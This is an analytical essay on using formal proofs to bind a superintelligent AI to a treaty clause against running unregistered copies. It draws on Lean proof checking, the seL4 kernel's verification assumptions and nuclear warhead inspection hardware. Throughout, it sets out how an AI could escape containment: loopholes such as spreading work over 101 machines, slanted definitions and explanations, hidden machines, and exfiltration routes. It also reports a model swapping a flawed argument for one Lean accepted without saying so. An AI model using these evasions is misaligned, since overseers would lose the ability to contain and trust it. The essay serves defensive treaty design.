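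The clause also needs a limit on which machines belong to the group. Without one, every phone that sends the AI a question belongs because it does a little of the work, so the AI would break the clause by answering. If a machine counts only when it does at least 1% of the arithmetic, the AI can spread the arithmetic evenly over 101 unregistered machines, none of which would count.

The word "machine" could mean a physical computer or a virtual machine, which is a program that behaves like a separate computer. Cloud companies rent out virtual machines and can move them between physical computers while they run. If the register lists virtual machines, a registered one could move to a building that no inspector knows about. If it lists physical computers by serial number, the owner could keep the numbered case and fill it with far more powerful chips. If the AI can get entries added to the register,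 it could register a machine one second before using it.

After some repairs, the clause might read:

*For every time t, program p and group S of physical computers: if p descends from the AI, and the computers in S together carried out p in the 24 hours before t, each doing at least 1% of the arithmetic, then every computer in S had been on the register, with its present chips, for at least 30 days.*

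This version is better than the first, but it still permits the twin, the slow thinker and the 101 machines. Lowering the 1% threshold would catch more evasions, but it would also catch more phones.

If the clause is too strict, an honest AI cannot prove it, so the humans withhold the budget and somebody investigates. But if the clause is too loose, the checker accepts the proof and nobody has a reason to look for the error.

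### Correct proofs of other statements

Mathematicians know both errors. Xena gives a two-line Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* at least 3, *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> does not equal *c*<sup>*n*</sup>. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This is the strict kind of error, and anyone trying to prove the statement would soon discover it.

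A treaty can fail even if the formula follows the negotiators' sentence exactly, because the sentence itself may be loose. Something similar happened in mathematics in November 2025, when an AI system from the company Harmonic proved problem 124 on a website that collects the questions of the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Lean statement matched the website's wording, but that wording left out a condition that made the problem hard. Erdős had posed the harder version elsewhere.

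OpenAI's releases in 2026 are the largest test so far of how people check such statements. In May, a model disproved an Erdős conjecture about unit distances. OpenAI privately sent the proof to mathematicians, nine of whom signed a paper about it. The ten results in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026), released in August, came with Lean proofs instead. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a company blog post, an accompanying file listed the twelve main formal statements, so a reader could compare those with the text instead of following 249 pages of argument. The review status in the file was "agent-reviewed".

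The October release was much larger, with 722 manuscripts on 372 problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Xena's figure of 45% covers every manuscript with any Lean code. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) put the share with a complete Lean certificate at 42%. Four days after the release, they wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. In its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promises more formal proofs but describes no check of the statements.

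In November, Xena reported that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its Lean code proves only Corollary 5.4, a lesser result. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and Xena guesses that OpenAI published before some formal versions were finished. Still, anyone who assumed that Lean code meant a machine had checked the main theorem would have been wrong about one in eight of these theorems.

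Xena therefore tells readers to compare the formal statement with the one in the paper first, and then to compile the code themselves. Both steps can be laborious. When Anthropic asked for an opinion on its 13 million lines of Lean code for Fermat's Last Theorem, the blogger ran out of memory trying to compile them and could finish only after Anthropic provided a 96-core machine. The verifier of a treaty could not rely on the prover for a machine in this way.

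A statement is hard to read when it depends on long definitions. A recent Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, takes more than 10,000 lines just to state. The classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom Math proved in Lean in October, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. These definitions are in a library that Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative's *Tau Ceti* page describes as written entirely by AI, with humans reviewing the plans. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully.

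Xena argues that the best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom found a proof. The theorem is that every finite simple group, a basic building block of symmetry, belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. If the code defined one of the exceptions wrongly, that group would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and could not be proved. This is a good argument for the classification, but it fails for the register clause. A mistake that permits more behaviour makes the clause easier to prove, so a proof is no evidence against such a mistake.

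### When the explanation and the proof differ

The AI may also explain in ordinary language how it keeps the clause, but a valid proof does not show that the explanation is true. Bastounis and colleagues compared OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, with the Lean version. The written proof establishes that a solution can break down in finite time. Lean checked the theorem, so it is not in dispute. But one written lemma controls a quantity using four extra derivatives, whereas the matching Lean lemma needs five and so proves less. In another pair, the written and Lean lemmas give different bounds by different methods.

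A small example from the same paper shows the cause. A user gave ChatGPT a wrong proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative for *x* ≥ −1. The proof factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², but the correct factors are (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). When asked to translate the argument into Lean, ChatGPT returned a proof with the correct factors. Lean accepted this supposed translation, but the user's argument was still wrong. A model that keeps revising until Lean accepts the result has an incentive to replace a bad argument instead of reporting it.

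A mismatch between the AI's explanation and its proof doesn't affect the treaty's budget decision, for which the humans need only the clause, but it matters if they act on the explanation. For example, an AI might write that it complies because every outgoing connection passes through one monitored gateway, while its proof relies on something else. The humans might then remove other safeguards that they believe the gateway makes unnecessary.

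Translations of the statements themselves often go wrong. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) tested how often AI systems could translate competition problems from English into formal statements and then prove them. Published systems had reported success rates of 97% for translating and 69% for proving, which should give about 67% for both steps together. The actual rate was about 36%, because a proof earned credit only if it settled the problem as originally worded. Much of the loss came from the benchmark itself, in which the English and formal versions of more than half the problems did not match. *ReForm* (2025) similarly found that human experts had made errors of meaning in up to 38.5% of cases. AI models have improved so much since then that their 2025 scores are a poor guide to their current performance, but the human error rate still matters because people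 have not improved and a treaty relies on them to read the formula.

No comparable rate exists for the October release, but *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, by seven experts on formal mathematics (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), says that many of the release's formal and informal texts differ in subtle or significant ways. Matching the two is also easier in mathematics than in a treaty, because a term like "prime number" has had an exact meaning for over two thousand years and nobody gains by distorting it.

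### Making the gap smaller

Short statements built from familiar definitions are the easiest to check. In July 2026 an AI found a counterexample to a 60-year-old question of the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck, and another AI wrote it up as a 1,076-line Lean file. Xena's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* reports that its author needed less than five minutes to confirm that the statement was the right one and that the proof compiled. This was quick because the statement used only concepts from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, which experts have reviewed. Likewise, Leech and colleagues see little room for rigging in the October result on the Riemann zeta function, whose formal statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's definition of the function. Lean's public benchmark applies the same principle by favoring problems that need at most about a page of new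 definitions.

No formal library contains a well-tested definition of "copy of an AI". The drafters could sometimes choose a clause that doesn't need one, such as a limit on how much data may leave the registered machines, since bytes are easy to define. But a limit of one gigabyte a day would let an AI whose weights fill a terabyte leave in under three years, and the signatories would have to decide whether that is slow enough. Where a new definition is unavoidable, somebody who knows the subject should write it. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that subject experts guide the building and upkeep of formal libraries. For the register clause, those experts would include people who run data centres.

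Mathematicians gain confidence in a new definition by proving facts that ought to follow from it. Joseph Myers points out in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a forum discussion that began with Rute (2025), that a definition may need a body of such facts before anyone can be sure it means what its author intended. Treaty drafters could do the same with examples. A single example with *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 would have exposed the false version of Fermat's Last Theorem. Before anyone writes the formula, the signatories would describe a few hundred situations and mark each as allowed or forbidden. The formula must count the shuffled network as a copy, but not a pocket calculator. The checker can then confirm that the formula gives the agreed answer in every case.

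The list should include flagrant breaches, because a formula that forbids nothing passes every test of permitted behaviour. The signatories should also withhold some examples from whoever drafts the formula, who could otherwise fit it to the list, just as the imitation was fitted to the test questions. Even then, the examples cover only cases people have thought of, and the AI has a strong reason to look for others.

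Other AI systems could help find behaviour that the formula permits but the signatories would reject. Xena reports that a tool from the company Logos quickly produced an explicit counterexample to a claim in an algebra text written by AI models. A human reader had missed the error. People can judge for themselves each example such a tool finds, so they would need to trust the tool only if they took an empty result as evidence that there are no loopholes.

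The humans can also have two teams translate the treaty separately and ask for a formal proof that the results are equivalent. If one team defines "copy" by weights and the other by behaviour, the shuffled network is a counterexample to their equivalence, and both teams learn that they need to discuss the word. This method is good at finding choices that one team made without noticing, but weak against an omission in the treaty. For example, two faithful translations of the website's wording of problem 124 would have agreed. As Knight and Leveson found with the missile-defence programs, separate teams also tend to make mistakes on the same hard parts, and two teams using the same AI model would probably do so more often.

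Translating the formula back into plain language lets people who can't read Lean help check it. A translator who has never seen the treaty writes down what the formula permits and forbids, and the signatories compare the two texts. Bastounis and colleagues object that someone must then check that the back-translation is faithful, which is the original problem in the other direction. They are right, but the comparison can still reveal errors if the translator spells out enough detail. "No cube is the sum of two cubes" sounds like Fermat's theorem, while "no cube, including 0, is the sum of two cubes, including 0" would make a reader question it. Likewise, "the AI runs no copies elsewhere" leaves out the 1%, so a useful back-translation would have to say that 101 machines can share a copy.

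After review, the parties should freeze the text, including every definition and library it uses, so that the prover can't change the statement to suit its proof. Comparator's challenge files do this for Lean, and Philipp's system locks approved specifications. But freezing the text also preserves any loophole the review missed. Google DeepMind invites readers to correct misstated problems in its library of open problems, *Formal Conjectures*. A treaty also needs a procedure for amendments, though a stricter one. If an amendment requires the AI's consent, the AI can keep any loophole it likes. If it doesn't, the humans can change the bargain after the AI has done its part, and the AI may foresee this and refuse to sign.

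### If the AI drafts the clause

Letting the AI write the formula would be risky, even though it would be the best drafter available. There are many reasonable definitions of "run", and the AI could pick one with a loophole that only it has noticed. A reviewer who asks whether the definition is reasonable would approve it. The errors in the October manuscripts were different, because nobody was trying to hide anything. Timothy Chow, in the same forum discussion, thinks that even when a paper's author is cooperative, it is very hard for an average referee to make sure that the Lean theorem is the one in the paper. He advises people to say explicitly what kind of adversary they are defending against, from a stubborn amateur to a nation-state with almost unlimited expertise. A superintelligence would be more capable than any adversary in that range.

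Letting the AI only explain the formula is not much safer. The party with the strongest interest in how people read the formula would be the one translating it back into ordinary language. Every sentence of the explanation could be accurate, and it could still steer attention away from the 1% threshold. The humans can reasonably ask the AI for objections, because they can check each one. If it warns them that their draft permits 101 machines to share a copy, they can confirm that by arithmetic. But they should give no weight to its assurance that no other loopholes remain.

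Mathematicians face a mild form of this problem. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), by an independent advisory group, restates the norm that authors should understand and verify a paper's argument and take full responsibility for it. The group warns that AI now produces arguments that the people who prompted it cannot understand or verify. A treaty could apply the norm to the formal clause but not to the proof. A handful of named people would have to explain every line of the clause, without the AI's help, to others who try to misread it. If they couldn't, the clause would be too long. This rule would probably exclude some precise and useful clauses, but the humans would know what they had agreed to.

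### Loopholes and human judgement

The legal paper *Treaty-Following AI* names loopholes as one of the main hurdles for agreements on advanced AI, because AI agents might exploit them whether or not a state had ordered it. It proposes building agents that carry out their state's instructions but refuse any action that would breach a designated treaty. The agents would interpret that treaty by the rules of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, or by special rules that the parties agree on, and a tribunal would handle disputes.

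The Vienna Convention requires a treaty to be interpreted in good faith, according to the ordinary meaning of its words in context and in light of its purpose. Under that rule the 101 machines are a clear breach, with no percentage needed, because the register exists so that people know where the AI is. The formula lacks this flexibility, but the flexibility depends on an interpreter who applies the purpose honestly. Treaty-following agents belong to states, whose engineers might train them to apply it that way. In a proof-based treaty the AI is the other party, and the humans wanted a proof because they couldn't rely on its good faith.

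Human judges can interpret the treaty instead. The international whaling convention lets governments permit the killing of whales "for purposes of scientific research", and Japan used this exception to take hundreds of whales a year in the Antarctic after commercial whaling had stopped. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's programme did not fall under the exception, because its design and conduct were not reasonable in relation to its stated aims. A formula written in 1946, when governments signed the convention, would probably not have drawn that line correctly, but the judges could draw it because they had an actual programme to examine. However, the case took nearly four years, and Japan started a new research programme the year after the ruling. If a dispute over a superintelligence took as long, the system could stay outside the register for all that time.

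The case for relying on judgement is therefore strongest for terms whose meaning depends on purpose, such as "copy". A formula can cover the list of registered computers, quantities of computing and deadlines. For the rest, the treaty could also ban any system that serves the same purpose as an unregistered copy, and let a panel decide which systems that includes.

A superintelligence might find it easier to persuade a panel than to fool a checker. The treaty could limit the damage by giving the panel only the power to withhold the AI's computing budget. The humans would release the budget if the checker accepts the proof and the panel raises no objection, so persuading the panel would gain the AI nothing that the formula did not already permit. But a frightened or unfair panel could deny the budget to an honest AI that had proved everything asked of it. The treaty could require the panel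 to name the specific conduct it objects to, give its reasons, and meet a deadline for each decision. It could also require the humans to release the withheld budget later if an appeal finds no breach.

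## Whether the proof's model matches the world: seL4 and other verified software

A proof of the register clause is about a model of the machines, not the machines themselves. Even if the drafters word the clause well and the AI proves it honestly, a copy could escape because a real machine does something the model leaves out.

Nobody has tried this with a treaty, but engineers have used software with formal proofs for over fifteen years and have recorded what went wrong. One of the longest records is for seL4, an operating system kernel, which is the part that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart. The designers of seL4 moved everything they could out of the kernel, so it has about 10,000 lines of code, while a mainstream operating system has tens of millions. seL4 runs in drones and electric cars.

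### What the seL4 proofs cover

On July 29, 2009, Australian researchers finished a formal proof that the C code of the seL4 kernel does what its specification describes and nothing more. Heiser (2026) writes in *seL4* that verifying the 8,500 lines of C took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Later proofs show that the kernel can stop a program from changing other programs' data, reading their secrets or using up their share of the machine. A treaty could require such a kernel on every registered machine, so that the AI could send data out only through channels the inspectors had opened.

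The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports that nobody has found a functional error in the verified code since 2009. The Foundation exists to promote seL4, but the code is public, so a critic who found an error could easily contradict this claim. In 2021 DARPA, a US defence research agency, invited hackers at a conference to take over a drone running seL4, and none succeeded. However, the developers have found small defects in every kind of kernel code that the proofs leave out.

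### The published assumptions

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what must be true for the proofs to apply to a real machine. The main items, and what later work has done about them, are:

| Assumption | Why the proofs need it | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| The compiler translates the C code correctly | The first proof stopped at the C code | Tools now compare the machine code with the C code on supported processors, so this assumption is gone there |
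| The start-up code works (about 1,200 lines) | The proofs begin once the kernel is in memory and in a consistent state | The team proved an earlier version, but not the current one |
| The assembly code works (about 340 lines on Arm processors) | This hand-written code enters and leaves the kernel and controls the hardware | Other groups have verified similar code, but seL4's is still an assumption |
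| The kernel manages caches correctly | The model leaves out these small, fast stores of recently used data | People review the code by hand |
| No device overwrites the kernel | Some devices write to memory directly, without going through the processor | A hardware filter called an IOMMU can limit where they write |
| The processor works as its manual describes | The proofs reason about the manual's instructions | Formal versions of some manuals exist, but nothing guarantees that a chip matches them |
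| Programs don't pass secrets through timing | The model has no clock | Research continues |

The compiler is the clearest success. The original proof, reported in Klein (2009), assumed that the compiler was correct. Tools now check the compiler's output, though they include solvers, which the Foundation considers less trustworthy than Isabelle, the proof assistant used for the other proofs. The gain is still large, because a compiler bug now does harm only if the tools miss it.

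With the filter, people no longer have to trust each device that writes to memory directly, but they must trust the filter and whoever sets it up. This would matter a great deal for an AI, whose chips constantly exchange data this way. The seL4 proofs also cover only one processor core at a time, whereas a large AI runs on thousands of chips. Installing seL4 in today's data centres would therefore not be enough to verify them.

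The authors are unusually candid about one entry on the list, virtual memory, which gives each program its own view of the computer's memory and can affect how the kernel reads its own data. They wrote down by hand the conditions that the kernel must meet for this to be harmless, and proved that it meets them. They say readers must trust them not to have missed a condition, because the checker can't detect a missing one.

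### Flaws that the seL4 model left out

In November 2012, seL4's researchers finished a proof that the kernel stops separated programs from passing information to each other, except by timing. They warned that the proof could miss a storage slot in the processor that the kernel never reads. Within a month of that warning, Anna Lyons found such a slot on the type of processor the proof was about, according to *BP* (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018). It held a small record that the processor uses to coordinate access to memory. The kernel didn't clear the record when it switched programs, so one program could leave a signal there for the next. The proof's model of the processor omitted the slot because the kernel never used it.

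The researchers then used proof to search a much fuller model of the Arm processor for other slots that the kernel should clear. This was sensible and more thorough than reading the model by eye, but it could find only slots that the fuller model included.

More flaws emerged in 2026. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (July 2026) describes a fault that let a program with enough privileges crash the whole system on some 32-bit Arm processors by requesting cache maintenance for a page of memory no longer in use. Every earlier version had the fault, including the verified ones, but the proofs remained valid because they assume that cache maintenance works. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, the next release followed an audit of code that the proofs don't cover, and Anthropic reported some of the problems.

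Cache management had been on the published list since 2009. Both honest auditors and attackers can use such a list to decide where to look.

Some wrong assumptions don't appear on any list because nobody has thought of them. In most models of memory, a cell changes only when a program writes to it. Rowhammer attacks violate this by accessing the same cells so often that bits in neighbouring cells flip. Spectre exploits processors that save time by guessing which instructions come next and running them early. A program may check that an entry exists before reading it, but the processor can read past the end of the list before the check finishes, which leaves traces in the cache. Before Spectre became public in January 2018, a careful engineer could have proved that no such traces appear, using a model that most experts would have accepted.

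Murray and van Oorschot conclude that a proof and a claim that a real system is secure are different kinds of statement. No experiment can refute the proof, because it follows from a model, but a single experiment may refute the claim about the real system. Rowhammer and Spectre exploit side effects of ordinary engineering, and a chip with a deliberately hidden function could depart much further from its model.

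### Bugs where proved code meets unproved code

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of the same data on several servers and coordinates the updates, which is notoriously hard to get right. They found 16 bugs:

- Eleven were in the shim layer, the code that connects the proved program to the network, the disk and the rest of the computer.
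- Two were in specifications.
- Three were in the tools that build and verify the programs.

They spent more than eight months looking for mistakes in the proved protocols and found none. They counted 12 such mistakes in a year of bug reports for four unverified systems. The comparison is rough, since the unverified systems were larger and had far more users, but it suggests the proofs prevented such mistakes.

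Many of the bugs came from simple assumptions about the software's environment. Verdi deleted its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between lost data. Another Verdi bug was in code that tools generated from a proved function. When a server came back after missing more than 500,000 requests, this code ran out of memory and crashed. The function was correct, but the proof did not cover its memory use.

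The most worrying bug for a treaty was in IronFleet's build tool. When the prover crashed, the tool read only the first part of the error report and reported that the program had passed, even if it contained a false assertion. A second bug, incompatible files in the IronFleet package, made the prover crash.

Fonseca and colleagues also built tests that target the assumptions instead of the proved code, and these detect 13 of the 16 bugs. They designed the tests after finding the bugs, so the figure doesn't show how many unknown bugs the tests would catch. But the bugs were concentrated in a few hundred lines of connecting code, so that code is a good place to start testing.

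AI-written software shows the same pattern. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a file compression program, and proved in Lean that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte returns the original. The April 2026 blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attack on it. The author asked Claude to look for flaws, after removing the proofs so that Claude wouldn't know the code was verified. Claude ran the program about 105 million times on odd or malformed inputs and found no memory errors in its Lean code. This is partly because the Lean language prevents many such errors even in programs without proofs.

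Claude did find two other flaws. One was in the part of lean-zip that reads an archive's header, which had no specification and no proofs. If the header of a 156-byte file gave the size of its contents as billions of gigabytes, the program would try to reserve that much memory and crash. The other flaw was in Lean's runtime. If a program requested nearly the largest number of bytes a computer can count, the runtime added 24 for its own records, and the total wrapped round to about 23. The program then copied its data into a space far too small. Every version of Lean 4 up to then had this flaw, so it could affect other verified programs too.

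The attack on WPA2, the standard that protected most Wi-Fi networks, did not depend on a programming mistake of this kind. In 2017 researchers showed that an attacker within radio range could make a device reinstall an encryption key it was already using. The device then encrypted new messages the same way as old ones, which can reveal their contents. Earlier proofs had shown that two connecting devices agree on a key and that the key stays secret. Both results held during the attack, because the attacker never learned the key. The proofs didn't cover what happens when a device installs the same key twice.

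*A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* later presented the first model detailed enough to detect the attack. The standard is more than 3,000 pages long, which helps explain why earlier models had left so much out. The new analysis showed that some of the repairs stop the attack and a larger class of similar ones. The researchers knew what the older models lacked because the people who found the attack had published it. A superintelligence in a treaty would have no reason to publish an attack it found.

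### Dickson and Omohundro on proofs about the physical world

Tegmark and Omohundro want to apply proofs to DNA synthesisers, drones and bots that try to influence public opinion. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that the models such proofs need don't exist and that nobody could collect the measurements to fill them in.

One of his examples is the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to rule out certain faults in the program, but they had no proof that the rover would land. In one analysis he cites, software accounted for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

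Living things are much harder to model. A proof that a new virus is harmless would need a model of the human body and measurements of its starting state. In 2022, researchers could simulate a very simple cell for only about 20 minutes of its life, and a human body has some 36 trillion cells. Scientists at Google spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, and the map filled 1.4 petabytes. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, compares what such a proof demands to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

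Social effects are also hard to model. Someone might post a chatbot's answer online, quote it in a speech or email it to a stranger. A proof that the answer will mislead nobody would need a model of everyone who sees it, and the modeller can't know in advance who they are. It also isn't clear what the proof should rule out, since a genuine photograph can mislead when someone shows it out of context.

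In the discussion under Dickson's post, Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark don't propose to prove that a DNA sequence is harmless. A committee would digitally sign the sequences it judged safe, and the proof would show only that the synthesiser refuses unsigned ones. This makes the simulated body unnecessary, but the committee would still have to answer the hard biological question of which sequences are safe. If it signs a dangerous one, the synthesiser will make it and the proof will still be valid.

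Omohundro also denied that a proof about the future always requires a simulation. For example, the total energy of an ideal weight on a spring never changes, so one can prove without calculating the weight's path that it will never swing beyond a certain point. He also pointed to bridges, which engineers build by well-tested rules. One critic objected that someone could deliberately design a bridge that follows every rule and still collapses. Omohundro agreed that today's rules wouldn't withstand a powerful adversary. He wants proofs that cover every action available to a specified class of adversaries. Someone would then have to decide what a superintelligence can do, and Spectre and WPA2 suggest that people would leave things out.

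Dickson's objection about biology hardly affects the register clause, which covers where programs run, not what they do to anyone. A guarantee about the registered machines is the limited kind Omohundro has in mind. But another of Dickson's objections does apply. He asks how anyone would know that the machine in the room matches the one in the proof, with the same wiring and no back door, and concludes that such proofs need continuous physical inspection. Omohundro's answer is tamper-sensing hardware that erases its secret keys when someone interferes with it, which could help with machines the humans have already found.

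### Does the register list every machine?

The choice of model can make the clause trivial to prove by accident. If the model contains only registered machines, then "every running copy is on a registered machine" is true by definition, whatever the AI does. A useful model must include an outside world. The AI could then prove that too little data ever leaves the registered machines to rebuild it elsewhere. To conclude that the clause holds, the humans must still assume, as before, that no copy had already left and that the model omits no way out. They must also know that nobody outside has built a copy independently. If a copy was already running in a warehouse on the treaty's first day, the AI could still supply a valid proof of containment every quarter.

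The humans therefore need to know about every computer that could run the AI, and they can't learn from the register whether it is complete. One reader told Omohundro that a hostile AI would build its own computers underground or off the planet. Omohundro called the problem "potentially huge". His long-term design requires all AIs to operate under a single proven infrastructure, and he considers the period before that the most dangerous. He suggested networks of sensors that provably report nothing except a specified danger, so that countries might accept them on their territory. He thought these might reveal AIs hidden in the desert, but added that he didn't yet understand the dynamics very well. The argument for limited guarantees therefore leaves this part of the clause open.

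Counting chips would be a start. Suppose factories have made 10 million chips of a suitable kind, the register lists 9.7 million, and inspectors have watched the destruction of 250,000. Then 50,000 are missing, and if the AI needs 500 chips, the missing ones could run 100 copies. Such a count can reveal gaps in the register but can't show that it is complete, because there may be a secret factory or the AI may have learned to use chips that nobody counted. Omohundro noted in 2024 that a small language model could already run on a $90 computer. A register of large data centres works only if no dangerous version of the AI can do the same.

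The humans could also compare the register with a second list made by someone else, for instance from satellite images of waste heat. Suppose the second list has 500 sites, of which 490 are on the register. If those 500 are a fair sample of all sites, the register covers about 98% of the total. With 9,800 registered sites, there would be about 200 unregistered ones, including the ten on the second list. This method works well for sites whose owners forgot to register them. A site built to stay hidden would probably be missing from both lists, so the estimate of unregistered sites could be much too low.

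Another test is to have one team hide 30 computers around the world and a second team search for them without being told where they are. If the second team finds all 30, the humans can be about 95% confident that it would find at least 90% of machines hidden in the same way. But a superintelligence would probably hide its machines better than the first team, and a single missed site is enough to break the clause.

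### Narrower claims, cautious bounds and measurements

The simplest way to depend less on the model is to prove a narrower claim. Proving that no registered machine sends out more than a gigabyte a day requires a model of those machines and their cables, whereas proving that no copy of the AI runs anywhere else requires a model of the whole world. The parties could ask for a proof of the first claim and leave the second to inspectors. This doesn't give the signatories everything they wanted, but it stops them from treating a proof about registered machines as evidence that no copies run elsewhere.

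The humans can also restrict the machines until they fit the model. One of seL4's proofs assumes that devices never interrupt the processor, so anyone who wants its guarantee has to turn interrupts off and have programs check the devices regularly instead. This makes the devices slower, which many users wouldn't accept, but it seems a small drawback for a machine that holds a superintelligence.

Where the model has to describe the physical world, a cautious limit is safer than a detailed prediction. Omohundro suggests using well-tested physics to calculate how much time and energy an adversary would need to break a model's assumptions. But the most certain limits are often too generous to be useful. Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. At room temperature, this would allow about 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> erasures a second on one watt, so the law does not rule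 out a very capable AI running on that little power. A limit based on today's best chips would be far tighter, but the AI might design better chips.

Limits on communication are more promising because the humans can build them in. If the only cable out of a site can carry 1,000 bits a second, sending a terabyte of weights takes about 250 years. If the AI compressed itself to a hundredth of that size, it would still need two and a half years. Apart from its skill at compression, the AI's thoughts and intelligence don't affect this calculation, but the calculation assumes there is no second way out, such as a radio signal or a technician with a memory card.

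The humans should therefore keep taking measurements that could prove the model wrong. They could put their own meter on the cable and compare its total with the traffic that the model allows, or look for radio signals in a building that is supposed to emit none. A mismatch would show that the model or the meter was wrong, even if nobody yet knew how. Under the treaty, the humans could then withhold the next computing budget until engineers had found the cause and, if the model was at fault, the AI had proved the clause again for a corrected one. An honest AI would sometimes lose computing time to a broken meter, so it would be worth installing two. Agreement between the measurements and the model would not show that the model is complete, since a meter on the cable can't detect the memory card.

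## The hardware: 1970s processors for inspecting nuclear warheads

A processor that miscalculates, by accident or by design, can make a sound proof checker accept a proof it should reject. Nuclear weapons experts have worked on a similar problem since the late 1980s, because an inspector may have to rely on a machine that the other side could have rigged.

### A green light on the host's machine

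In the early 2000s, Russian inspectors visited the United States to confirm that some weapon components were real. The components were secret, so the inspectors were not allowed to examine them. Instead, their hosts showed them a green light on a radiation detector. According to Princeton Engineering's *Pac-Man-era microchip could help gobble up nuclear warheads*, one of the Russians said the test proved only that the Americans had a green LED and a battery.

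The Americans showed so little because a warhead's radiation can reveal how much plutonium or uranium it contains and how the material is arranged. Engineers therefore build devices called information barriers, which measure the radiation, process the data out of sight, and display only "pass" or "fail". But the host owns the weapon and controls the building, and if it also builds the device, it can make the device display "pass" whenever it likes.

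The host must be sure that the device leaks no secrets, and the inspector must be sure that the result is real. Precautions that reassure one side tend to worry the other. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes the rules of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, which expired in February 2026. Inspectors who brought their own equipment had to send it 30 days ahead. The host could spend eight hours examining and partly dismantling it in their presence, and stored it between uses. These rules protected the host's secrets but also gave it opportunities to tamper with the equipment.

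Vavrek and colleagues built an example of such tampering. Suppose both sides know an inspection will take place on Friday between 2 and 3 p.m. The host removes a tenth of the nuclear material from a warhead and keeps it. The host also hides a small program in the detector that counts about one gamma ray in ten twice during that hour only, so the total looks right.

### Thirty years without an accepted device

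Most designers of information barriers wanted them to be simple, but few managed it. One American system used five computers, and its successor ran Windows XP. Britain and Norway began a simpler design in 2007. Alexander Glaser, who works on nuclear disarmament at Princeton, says that people keep adding features until nobody fully understands the device. *Disarmament Hacking 2.0* (Kütt, Göttsche and Glaser) describes his own group's 2016 attempt. It used a small modern computer running Linux, and the maker had not published the full hardware design.

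Simplicity alone would not have been enough. An inspector might want to take the device home after a measurement to examine it thoroughly, but the host won't allow this because the device may by then contain the warhead's secrets. Kütt and Glaser (2019) conclude in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* that no device has ever satisfied both the inspector and the host.

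### The Apple IIe prototype

Kütt and Glaser chose the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor that ran early home computers and arcade machines, for inspecting nuclear warheads. It has 4,237 transistors, while a modern processor has billions, and it typically runs at one million clock cycles a second. They chose it because a slow chip with little memory leaves hardly any room for hidden functions, and because nobody in the 1970s could have sabotaged it to defeat an inspection device that did not yet exist.

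Their prototype is an Apple IIe from the early 1980s with two extra circuit cards and an ordinary radiation detector. It compares each warhead with a template, the radiation pattern of a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine, for instance because the inspectors picked it at random from a missile. A measurement has four steps:

1. Gamma rays hit a crystal of sodium iodide and produce flashes of light, which the detector turns into voltage pulses. A higher pulse means a more energetic gamma ray.
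2. The computer sorts the pulses by height into 256 channels and stops after 262,144 of them, which takes two to three minutes at a typical rate.
3. Welding rods containing thorium surround the crystal and emit gamma rays of a known energy. The computer finds this peak and uses it to correct the energy scale.
4. The computer merges the channels into 12 broad bins and compares the count in each bin, *M*, with the template's count, *T*. It adds up (*M* − *T*)² ÷ *T* over the bins, and the item passes if the total is below an agreed threshold.

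If the template has 10,000 counts in a bin and the measurement has 10,100, that bin adds 1 to the total, about what chance alone would produce. A count of 10,500 would add 25.

Kütt and Glaser used a small source of radioactive cobalt to stand in for a genuine warhead. The fake was the same source with some weak caesium placed further away. They measured each 150 times, and the two sets of totals were clearly separate. This shows that a 6502 can do the calculation, though laboratory sources are much simpler than a warhead. A follow-up by Glaser, Barak and colleagues, *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2020), applied the 12-bin comparison to a 4.5-kilogram plutonium ball, which passed in all 100 measurements. The paper reports no test with a fake plutonium ball.

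### Inspecting a chip from the 1970s

The smallest features on a 6502 are about eight thousandths of a millimetre wide, large enough to see under an ordinary microscope. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip, worked out its complete circuit from the pictures, and built a working replica from separate transistors. An inspector could open a sample chip and compare it with the published circuit, transistor by transistor. The prototype's program is only about 4,000 bytes long, so a person can read all of it. It is written in assembly language, which translates almost directly into machine instructions, so inspectors don't have to trust an elaborate compiler.

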